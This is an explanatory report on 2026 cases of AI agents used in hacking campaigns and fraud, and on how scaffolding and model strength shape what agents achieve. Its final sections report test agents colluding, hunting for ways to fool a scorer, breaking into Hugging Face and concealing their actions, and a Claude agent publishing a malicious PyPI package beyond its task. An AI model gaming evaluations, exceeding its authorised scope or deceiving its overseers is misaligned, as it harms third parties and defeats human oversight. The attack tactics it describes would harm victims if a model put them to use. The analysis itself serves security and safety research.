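Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the campaign to a single hacker who described their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Between 25 September and mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies, a success rate of about one in twelve. The agents appeared to run on a mix of the Chinese model DeepSeek and Claude Code.

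A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and came across an exposed control panel. They found a subtle flaw in it and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said this was not "script kiddie stuff", a term for the work of unskilled hackers who use other people's tools.

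The timing also suggests that nobody supervised the agents closely. A hundred successful intrusions at 23 hours each add up to 2,300 hours, but the campaign had lasted only about three weeks, or 504 hours. On average, at least four or five successful intrusions must have been running at once, day and night, along with the failed attempts.

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. That is about $4.17 for each of the 1,200 attempts:

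cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate = $4.17 / 0.083 ≈ $50

The low success rate hardly mattered because each attempt was cheap. Even if only 1% of attempts had worked, a breach would have cost about $420 at the same price per attempt. Harder targets would probably take longer and cost more. The estimate leaves out servers and the hacker's time.

The damage is less clear than the number of breaches. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had hit a standalone site with product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged breaches, but most of the companies did not reply. The number of breaches therefore depends largely on the panels, where an agent's false report of success could look much like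 a true one. Some of the sites may also have had little connection to the companies' internal networks, so breaking into them is weaker evidence of what an agent could do inside those networks.

### Other operations with many agents

BOSSAI, the system of 12 agents run by one operator, was less efficient. The operator had told the agents to work without interrupting them, and Acronis found that the agents produced more material than one person could easily handle. Acronis did confirm thefts of medical and personal data from universities and emergency services.

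Another attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a platform for authorised security testing, to divide an operation among 44 agents. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security company TrendAI found reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. Each report had the same format and an index of evidence. The attacker had carried out "validation activity" against the organisations, which does not mean the attacker breached them. The number of agents is weak evidence of what the system could do, since 44 agents may be one model with 44 sets of instructions. TrendAI does not know which models the attacker used.

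TrendAI compared this case with two others in which people did more of the work. In one, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns during 2026 and seems to have used AI only to write tools. TrendAI's Japanese-language account, *ARTEXだけではない* (Trend Micro, 2026), concludes that attackers still get in through outdated or badly configured systems, however much AI they use.

Microsoft's report *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) linked an intrusion at an internet provider to a CyberStrikeAI console. The Hacker News reported in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) that the attacker reached subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recorded command and planted remote-control code on three more servers within 13 minutes. The attacker also kept changing accounts, tools and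 routes after failures, which is a better sign of an agent than speed, since ordinary scripts can be that fast too. But Microsoft said the evidence does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

### What people still did

People did much of their work before the agents started or after the agents finished. A typical Cairn task covered online shops in four countries that had a certain amount of traffic and had already passed an automated check that they accepted orders. Fagerland thinks the hacker had automated much of how these tasks were submitted, but somebody must have decided what kind of shop was worth attacking, which probably saved the agents a lot of wasted effort.

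GTG-10007's members built the workflows and read their output. They also took part directly when a workflow produced a way into a network, or when they had got in with weak or stolen credentials. This hands-on work was all against victims in China, although the automated workflows targeted organisations around the world. GTG-20006's operators kept improving their instruction files, so a workflow that ran smoothly in its third month may have depended heavily on corrections people made in the first two.

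### Why scaffolding weakens the evidence about a bare agent

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task loses early details unless its scaffolding saves them, for example in memory files or shared blackboards. Schedulers restart agents that have stopped, and laboratory tests catch some of the agents' mistakes. Together, these parts divide a long operation into shorter jobs, so no single agent has to keep track of the whole.

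The effect can be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, and a single mistake ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent. An agent working without checks finishes with probability:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Now add scaffolding that catches every mistake and gives the agent one more try, with the same chance of success. Each step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the agent finishes with probability:

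0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95%

The model is equally good in both cases, though someone who saw only the second result might conclude that it almost never fails at long tasks. In practice the improvement would usually be smaller, because real checks miss some mistakes and an agent that fails once may fail the same way again.

Saved memory can also contain other people's knowledge. A success in Cairn may have depended on a hint that a person posted, so an investigator has to check for hints before calling a project unaided. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with a Claude add-on based on more than 85,000 past software flaws. Google says such material can steer a model towards flaws it might otherwise overlook. The same model might be noticeably worse at finding flaws without the add-on.

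Attackers can now easily get good scaffolding. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported that most of those servers hosted tools such as ARTEX, a ready-made agent framework. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reported that several groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, have used ARTEX to speed up their existing work. Withdrawing one framework may do little to stop attackers. The Hacker News reported that the owner of CyberStrikeAI discontinued its open-source version in November because attackers were abusing it, but that the attacker at the internet provider had already been replacing it with a modified copy of ARTEX.

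A 23-hour intrusion by Cairn's agents is better evidence of what a company's own agent could do if the company has given that agent similar scaffolding. It is weak evidence about a billing agent that starts afresh with every customer, because that agent can't continue a project from one conversation to the next. It applies much better to a coding agent with memory files, helper agents and scheduled runs, which already has many of the same parts as Cairn's agents, for legitimate reasons.

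An agent that can write and run code might also build some of the missing parts itself. GTG-10007 and GTG-20006 both used Claude to help build their systems, so models can do some of this engineering. But people decided what to build and corrected mistakes, and it is unclear how far an agent would get without them.

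## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud means deceiving people, who may become suspicious without showing it, so an agent may get less warning of failure than when it breaks into a network, where computers usually return an error. A romance scammer has to keep the details of a false identity, such as a job and home town, consistent from day to day, and then persuade someone to hand over money. Other frauds abuse ordinary business procedures. If someone changes a supplier's bank details in a company's records, the finance department may pay the next genuine invoice into a thief's account.

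An employee who redirects a payment this way uses access the company provided, and a company's own agent could have the same access. But the published cases contain little direct evidence of agents doing this. In most of them, a model wrote text or code, and a person sent it, submitted it or collected the money.

### Text for people to send

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into a "ping" (first contact), a "zing" (stirring up emotion) and a "sting" (taking the money). In an operation OpenAI named "False Witness", scammers who were very likely in Cambodia used ChatGPT at all three stages. They posed as at least six law firms offering to help fraud victims recover their money, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's internet crime centre. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements, produce a fake bar association membership card and draft demands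 for payment. But they most often used it to translate their conversations with targets, which they held themselves on private messaging apps.

In 2025 Anthropic found a similar arrangement offered to scammers as a service. A Telegram bot generated messages for romance scams and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence). Anthropic thinks such tools help people write persuasively in a foreign language, without the awkward phrasing that often exposes a scam. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but these were its customers, and Anthropic gives no figure for victims or losses.

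A convincing false identity needs more than fluent text. In October 2025 OpenAI described Chinese-language operators who used ChatGPT to write polite phishing emails from invented academics and conference organisers. The operators adjusted the tone and regional wording but left implausible placeholder contact details in the signatures.

### Personas that talked to victims

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains the clearest case of a model talking directly with victims. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

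No one approved the replies individually. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Users had a limited allowance for matching and messaging, and paid to refill it. The studio could therefore make money by keeping people chatting, which is probably easier than persuading someone to transfer their savings.

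About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid to send messages, make live video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. A smaller model from another company offered the workers three replies to choose from, so some of their messages were AI-written too. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and played pre-recorded video when no worker was available. Claude's conversation was therefore only one of the reasons users had to believe the apps were genuine.

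The totals give a rough idea of how long the personas had to stay convincing:

2,360,000 messages / 25,000 people ≈ 94 messages per person

This is an upper limit on the average, because there were at least 25,000 people. Many of them probably talked to several personas, so a typical conversation may have been much shorter. The case is strong evidence that a model can hold a huge number of conversations in character, but weaker evidence that it can maintain one false identity for months. The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The share of users who did would be the best measure of how well the deception worked, but Anthropic has not published that share or how much users spent.

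Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and nothing in the conversations revealed the false advertising or the payments. In most exchanges, Claude may therefore have cooperated because it did not know about the fraud. But that cannot explain the small number of exchanges in which its written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and it still replied in character.

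In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, a network that was very likely in Cambodia used a chatbot and human staff to scam Indonesian men. It advertised a fake dating agency, choosing advertising keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and sent targets to Telegram. There, human staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated messages. A supposed mentor pressed each victim to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments. Finally, the scammers invented fees to extract one more large sum, which they called the "kill", and then blocked the victim.

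The scammers' prompts suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. It also found that the targeted advertisements appeared to be a key reason people engaged, so some of the scam's success may have come from reaching receptive people rather than from the chatbot's persuasiveness.

Human staff handled much of the later conversation, but this does not show that the chatbot would have failed at it. The scammers may have been unwilling to trust software with their most valuable victims, or may have expected the model to refuse. Scam-centre labour may also be so cheap that automating it saves little.

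### Holding a job under a false identity

North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, which brings in money despite international sanctions. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers were using Claude to invent work histories, tailor résumés, rehearse interviews and get through coding tests in real time. Once hired, they used it to write code, fix bugs, respond to reviewers and compose messages to colleagues.

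Most of the use was for technical work:

| Type of work | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Front-end development (the parts of a website that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Back-end development (servers and databases) | 3% |

Anthropic judged about 80% of the use consistent with active employment, so the workers relied on Claude mainly to keep their jobs. A job tests a false identity for longer than a dating conversation does, because an employer expects new work every week and colleagues can ask about last week's. But Claude did not maintain the false identity alone, since in Anthropic's examples a person asked for each piece of help and presumably passed the result on to the employer.

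Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, debug it or communicate professionally without Claude. Its reconstructed prompts include questions about how to use Outlook and what a message about a picnic meant. The conclusion is plausible for some of the workers, but the logs cannot confirm it because they don't show what the workers could have done without help. Competent programmers also give routine work to a model. There is even less evidence that the workers succeeded in their jobs. Anthropic relied on public reporting for its statement that they held positions at Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue.

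Like Anthropic, OpenAI found this kind of misuse. The ten cases in its June 2025 report included deceptive employment schemes.

Among the fraud cases where the model is named, this one is the closest to misuse of legitimate workplace access, because the employers granted the access themselves. But the model mostly did work that an honest developer would also have asked for. Anthropic does not describe Claude logging in to an employer's systems on its own, or searching for or copying data the worker had no reason to open. The case is therefore evidence that a model can do much of the everyday work of a job that comes with credentials, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could exploit those credentials.

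### Payments through approved procedures

In late 2026 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued several warnings about attacks on payment systems. A 15 October notice in its *Advisories* linked publicly available agent frameworks to a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations. These tools shortened the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. The attackers exploited conventional weaknesses and returned within days to victims that had not fully fixed them.

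In November CERT-In linked such tools to unauthorised transfers from banks and financial technology companies. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reported that the tools wrote attack scripts, adapted malware to the responses of the victim's systems and did large parts of the work with little human intervention. The attackers increasingly struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. India's cybercrime centre, I4C, issued a similar warning, and Ranjan's *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (2026) reported that criminals had used AI agents to hack financial systems, steal funds and erase the evidence.

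A further notice of 20 November, also in CERT-In's *Advisories*, covers frauds that used the victims' own procedures. Attackers altered the business records or approval relationships that determine who gets paid, and legitimate payment systems then carried out the transactions. The victims included platforms that pay vendors and companies that support government-linked payments. A payment could pass all the usual checks because the false information was in the records those checks relied on.

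It is unclear whether agents were involved in these record changes. CERT-In reported attackers' use of agent frameworks in the same notice, but said this finding came from "separate threat-hunting activities". The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) presents the payments as a result of AI-assisted attacks, which is a stronger claim than the notice supports. The Crafty Falcon warnings are better evidence of a link because they describe AI tools and fraudulent transfers in one campaign, but the published accounts do not establish whether an agent or a person ordered the payments. According to The Hacker News, I4C described unauthorised transactions of several crore (a crore is 10 million), but CERT-In did not disclose the total or who was responsible.

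The method matters for restraint even if people made every change. Altering a payment record takes permission and some knowledge of how the company pays its suppliers, but no skill at exploiting software. An agent that maintains supplier accounts would already have the permission and could learn the procedure from its normal work. It would still need an account to receive the money, and the change would have to pass any independent check. CERT-In found that attackers had exploited gaps in such checks.

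A model can also help automate financial crime by writing software that then runs without the model. In 2025 a Spanish-speaking criminal used Claude Code to improve an online shop that tested and resold stolen credit cards. According to Anthropic, the software switched between three card-checking services when one failed, and tested cards in batches with deliberate delays.

### How much the models did alone

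The seven main cases differ in how directly the model dealt with victims or their money:

| Case | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram romance-scam bot | Wrote text | Used the text on victims |
| False Witness | Wrote and translated text | Exchanged messages with victims and demanded fees |
| North Korean workers | Wrote code and text | Held the jobs |
| Stolen-card shop | Wrote software | Ran the shop |
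| Date Bait | Conversed at first contact, then wrote text and some automated messages | Pressed victims for payments |
| Dating apps | Conversed with victims throughout | Made video calls and followed users |
| Indian payment frauds | Did parts of some intrusions; role in the payments unclear | Not reported in detail |

In four of the seven examples, the model only produced text or code. In two others it talked with victims, and only the Indian cases may include an agent that operated accounts or payments. The dating personas were the most independent, but Anthropic describes them only as replying to messages, and the apps collected the money. None of the seven is a documented example of an agent that found a victim, won their trust and took their money without a person's help.

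### Old methods and new scale

In October 2025 OpenAI argued that the attackers and scammers it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. OpenAI's stronger finding, that its models had given attackers no new offensive capabilities, was about hacking, not scams.

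The later cases mostly fit this view. Romance scams, fake lawyers and falsified payment records are older than language models. The clearest change CERT-In reported was in speed. False Witness used ChatGPT mainly to translate.

The dating apps fit less well. Fake profiles are an old trick, but this studio built its whole service around AI personas. Suppose that people had sent the 2.36 million messages instead, each writing one every 30 seconds for eight hours a day. One person would send 960 a day, so the studio would have needed:

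2,360,000 / (14 × 960) ≈ 176 people working every day

A large scam centre could employ that many people, so AI may have made the operation much cheaper rather than newly possible. But the studio did not simply speed up an existing team's work, although OpenAI's account would suggest it did.

The North Korean scheme previously relied on people with years of specialised training, which limited how many workers the regime could send. If Anthropic is right that untrained workers can now hold these jobs, AI has removed that limit, although the deception is unchanged. OpenAI's view therefore describes the tricks well but is less accurate about who can carry them out and on what scale.

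## Where directed agents failed

In the campaigns with published counts, directed agents failed more often than they succeeded. Cairn's agents got into about one target in twelve, and GTG-1002's into roughly four of 30. If agents with a criminal goal and purpose-built tools fail this often, a company's well-behaved agent may simply be unable to abuse its access. But some attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. The documented failures have four main causes, and several cases combine more than one:

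| Cause | What the failure implies about the agent's ability |
|---|---|
| The defence held | Little, if a skilled person would have failed too |
| The agent acted on a false belief | A real weakness, which better checking can reduce |
| The agent's engineering broke | A real weakness, mostly in long tasks |
| The operator could not use the result | Little, because the agent may have done its part |

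### The same operator with and without an agent

One Chinese-speaking operator attacked some targets with an agent and others by hand, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The OECD's machine-written entry on the case draws on July 2026 research by Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The operator sent tasks over Telegram to an agent that ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in the open-source framework Hermes Agent. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session on 7 May and found no instructions from the operator after the first task, though some may be missing.

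The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 copies of Langflow online and identified one vulnerable system. The attack failed because it needed a setting the system's owner had not enabled. The agent judged Langflow a poor target and surveyed ten product families for a better one. It chose n8n, a program for automating business tasks, partly because the attack code for it was popular on GitHub.

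The agent sampled roughly 100 of about 25,000 copies of n8n in China and found three running vulnerable versions. One of the three had web forms of the kind the attack used, but all the forms required a login. The agent reread the attack code and worked out that the attack wouldn't work on forms behind a login. It then scanned more than 50 other systems without finding an open form, and the log ends there.

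The operator had more success working manually. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network appliances and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming notebook.

This doesn't show that the operator was better at breaking in than the agent, because they attacked different products through different flaws. None of the four vulnerable systems the agent found met the conditions for its attack, so an expert using the same code would have failed on them too. The operator may have been better at choosing flaws. They ran an automated news service that collected reports of serious flaws from 17 sources, which probably gave them a better idea of which ones were worth trying than popularity on GitHub would.

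The manual attacks may also have involved AI. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in folders for developing exploits, and noted a link between those folders and the successful campaigns. The comparison may therefore be between two ways of using AI, though Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations.

Unit 42 concludes that the agent narrowly failed and would have got into systems with weaker settings. That is plausible, but the agent never got far enough to attempt lateral movement or exfiltration, so the session only weakly supports Unit 42's claim of a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". Unit 42 also credits the agent with hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. This seems generous, since the agent checked the versions of about 40 systems, which an ordinary script could also do quickly.

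The choice of model alone does not explain the failure. Cairn's agents appeared to run on a mix of Claude Code and DeepSeek. Paganini (2026), in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, described attackers who automated attacks with the same two tools and breached government systems.

### Thirty AI companies and an unreleased model

According to Anthropic, GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who got an AI vendor's evaluation system to disclose its keys, tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The criminal had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from one victim. In the four-day campaign against roughly thirty AI companies, the criminal repeated one successful attack with small changes.

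Anthropic does not report how many of the thirty companies the criminal breached. A stolen customer key probably gives access only to the models that customer is allowed to use. The agents could therefore have stolen many keys without a mistake and still brought the criminal no closer to the main goal, the unreleased model.

The number of failed routes is also less conclusive than it sounds. Suppose the criminal tried 13 routes and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of working. The chance that all 13 would fail is:

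0.9¹³ ≈ 25%

So each route could still have had a modest chance of success. The routes were probably not independent, and if one access rule blocked them all, the 13 failures amount to a single test of that rule. Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its defences held. It has not described the routes, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them came to succeeding.

The case is better evidence about access limits than about what agents can do. A company can set such a limit by giving its own agent a credential that works on only one system.

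### False beliefs and careless mistakes

Failures caused by the agent itself are better evidence of what agents can do. GTG-1002's agents, for example, reported credentials that did not work. The Chinese-speaking operator whose agent found a way to watch live-camera recordings later told it to take over a server. Cisco Talos found that the agent adapted code for an alleged new flaw in the web server software. The server showed signs of crashing, but the agent never gained control because it had made wrong assumptions about how the server arranged its memory.

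In the server case, the agent recorded that it had failed, so its operator knew. A false report of success causes more trouble. According to Anthropic, GTG-50020's workflow guarded against this by retesting each finding for working access before adding it to a report. The DeepSeek agent corrected itself without such a check when it reread the attack code, but it had already spent time on systems it could not enter.

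The same DeepSeek agent also ruined the operation's secrecy by mistake. Following a command sent over Telegram, it started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. The server exposed the operator's API keys, target lists and attack scripts and the agent's own logs to the internet, which gave Unit 42 most of its evidence. The operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying folders after use and turning off storage of Codex conversations.

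This mistake matters more for a company's own agent than the failed break-ins do. That agent already has a login, so it would not need to break in, but it might have to hide what it was doing.

### Repairing its own repairs

The bulk mailer in the Talos logs had an agent build and run a system to test whether old email addresses still worked. The system sent each address a real message and recorded whether it arrived and whether anyone opened it. The mailer knew the email business well but left the engineering to the agent, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it".

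The agent built a large working system that could handle tens of millions of records, but parts of it kept breaking. Mail providers check a digital signature to confirm where a message came from, and according to Google's figures, 0.0% of the messages passed this check, day after day. Gmail eventually limited how much of the mail it accepted. The system queued far more messages than it could deliver, and a memory fault crashed one of its dashboards. One report listed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, which is hard to believe for a list of old addresses.

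The operator often spotted such figures and told the agent to investigate. At one point the operator asked it to reconstruct who had changed what, and when. Talos found that the agent spent a substantial share of the recorded sessions fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

A simple model shows how quickly this kind of work can grow. Suppose that every change, including every repair, breaks something else with probability q, and that the agent notices and repairs every fault. For each change it originally planned, it will make on average:

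1 / (1 − q) changes

A share q of all its changes will then be repairs. If q is 0.4, a job of 100 planned changes takes about 167, of which 67 are repairs. If q is 0.8, it takes 500, of which 400 are repairs. The agent finishes in both cases, but the second job takes three times as many changes. The bulk mailer's agent did worse in one respect than the agent in this model, because it never fixed the signature fault during the recorded period.

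The case is good evidence that agents can be unreliable at long engineering work, particularly because Talos had detailed records of the sessions. But the operator was partly to blame, because he or she showed little interest in reviewing the code. The task also differed from most thefts, since a mail system has to keep working every day and a thief copying a customer database needs access to work only once. An agent that is poor at maintaining software might still be good enough to steal data.

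### What the FortiGate attacker could not use

By contrast, the attacker who logged in to more than 600 FortiGate firewalls often lacked the skill to use what the AI produced. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, and AWS reconstructed it from files the attacker had left on a public server. These included AI-written attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. AWS judged the commands technically accurate, but found that the attacker struggled whenever a network did not match the plan.

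Once inside victims' networks, the attacker targeted backup servers, which AWS considers possible preparation for ransomware. The attacker's notes mention known software flaws dating back to 2019 and record repeated failed attempts, in some cases because the flaw did not affect the target's operating system version. An AI-written scanning tool worked well enough for this attacker but broke on unusual inputs.

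Two of the four causes apply here. When a victim had installed the fix, the exploit failed, and it would have failed for a better operator too. In the other cases, a person had failed to adapt a plan that did not fit the network, so those failures provide little evidence about what an agent could do inside a network on its own.

AWS takes the attacker's habit of moving on from well-defended victims as a sign that the campaign's strength was its scale, not technical skill. That is probably right, but moving on was also sensible when the attacker was gaining access to about 15 new firewalls a day. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned networks a more patient attacker would have breached. The number of victims is lower than the number of firewalls, because AWS saw groups of devices that seemed to belong to the same organisation or service provider.

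The Addis Ababa attacker apparently made no money from his breaches, so he may have had a similar problem in the final stage of the crime.

### A finding from February 2026

The best-known statement of what agents could not do comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) dates the report's release to 3 February, during the FortiGate campaign. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the review, and more than 100 experts contributed.

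The review found that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and that agents could not do so reliably without human help, for instance to recover from simple errors. The second finding rests largely on research tests, which the review warned can miss some of a model's abilities. It noted that outsiders had reportedly used better scaffolding to get more out of some models than testers had before release.

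Later cases have made the first claim outdated. They include the unattended Hephaestus intrusions, Cairn's 23-hour break-ins and the 34-hour theft by a ShinyHunters affiliate's agents. People still chose the goals of these operations, and usually the targets.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test is further evidence against it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a brief on the incident in September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In the brief, he named three conditions for losing control of an AI system, including the ability to pursue a harmful goal. He said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

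The claim about reliability has held up better. Nobody knows how many of the 1,200 sites Cairn could have entered, so its low success rate fits both an agent that works reliably on weak sites and one that often fails on them. Published misuse cases cannot settle how reliable such an agent is, but tests on a fixed network can.

### Why old failures set no ceiling

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such a test on several generations of OpenAI's models. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and the designers planted no route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, less than five months before AISI published the results.

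*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes two models that were given only the general goal of compromising a company's network and had no help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, a run of 12 would happen only about one time in twenty:

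0.78¹² ≈ 5%

The rate could be quite different on other networks. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, and no defenders were watching it. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the agents more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, although it didn't give them any credentials. These conditions make the test easier than a real attack. But if all three models faced the same setup, these conditions cannot explain why the newer models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

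*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports a smaller improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with average success on complete attack scenarios rising from 27% to 59%. These scenarios test whether a model can adapt its plan and recover when a step fails, and the February review described weaknesses in both. In a separate test of finding zero-days, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

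Better models will probably make fewer false assumptions and break less of their own code. They may also get past defences that stopped older models, as they did on Zero Energy by finding routes the designers had not planned. A rule that leaves no way in will stop strong and weak models alike, but a company cannot conclude that its rules are that good just because an older model failed.

The models in the misuse cases were often not the strongest available. The operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities. A company might run its own agent on a stronger model. Criminals will probably gain access to similar abilities, since AISI estimates, as 陈 reported, that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. On that basis, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight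 models to reach comparable hacking ability by 2027.

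## What agents have done when nobody asked them to attack

A person who directs an attack sets the goal and usually picks the target. They may also provide tools, correct the agent's mistakes, tell it to keep going when it stalls, and find a way to profit from what it steals. Cases of directed misuse can't show which of these contributions an agent needs, because a person was always involved.

Three sets of incidents that came to light in 2026 are better evidence. In each, agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. The testers had given the agents hacking exercises and switched off safeguards that normally block such work, and the agents had a route to the internet, so these cases differ from an ordinary office agent turning on its owner.

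### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were told to use only that flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. But in an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw does not lead to the flag, which made the task impossible for many agents.

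METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied logs from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents, usually those with impossible tasks, searched the store for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents, and began leaving messages. About 1,200 agents made contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

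Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They did not submit them because they believed a scoring program would read their logs and reject flags obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to fool this program, but OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had.

The search led to Hugging Face because one agent had come across a restricted dataset there containing another model's attempts at similar exercises. On 10 July, a second agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers return private files, and hundreds of other agents dropped their own projects to help. By the afternoon, agents could run code on the servers and were moving through the company's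 infrastructure, where they reached private database records and code repositories. Some agents also tried to conceal or falsify what they had done.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many had several reasons, with 97 showing interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' logs, and 21 in helping their peers. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. It also warned that its analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The broad finding about motive still seems reliable because the agents' messages and reasoning both support it.

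Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. By then, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had broken into a technology company but gained nothing that helped with their task.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving something up). But of the 533 agents that had been in contact with other agents for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

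These were far from 700 independent decisions. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and they could see what the others were doing. One justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 700 were also a small share of all the agents OpenAI had launched. If there were at least 20,000, the share was:

700 / 20,000 = 3.5% at most

Most of the others never found the message board, so the 3.5% depends largely on how often agents came across the opportunity. The 90% better measures what agents did once others had found a way in and asked for help.

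### Anthropic's four incidents

Each agent in Anthropic's incidents worked alone. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January 2026. Irregular built the exercises.

Each prompt described a fictional scenario and asked Claude to retrieve a flag from a target machine. Claude was supposedly in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

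In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and first tried to buy a phone number so it could get one. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

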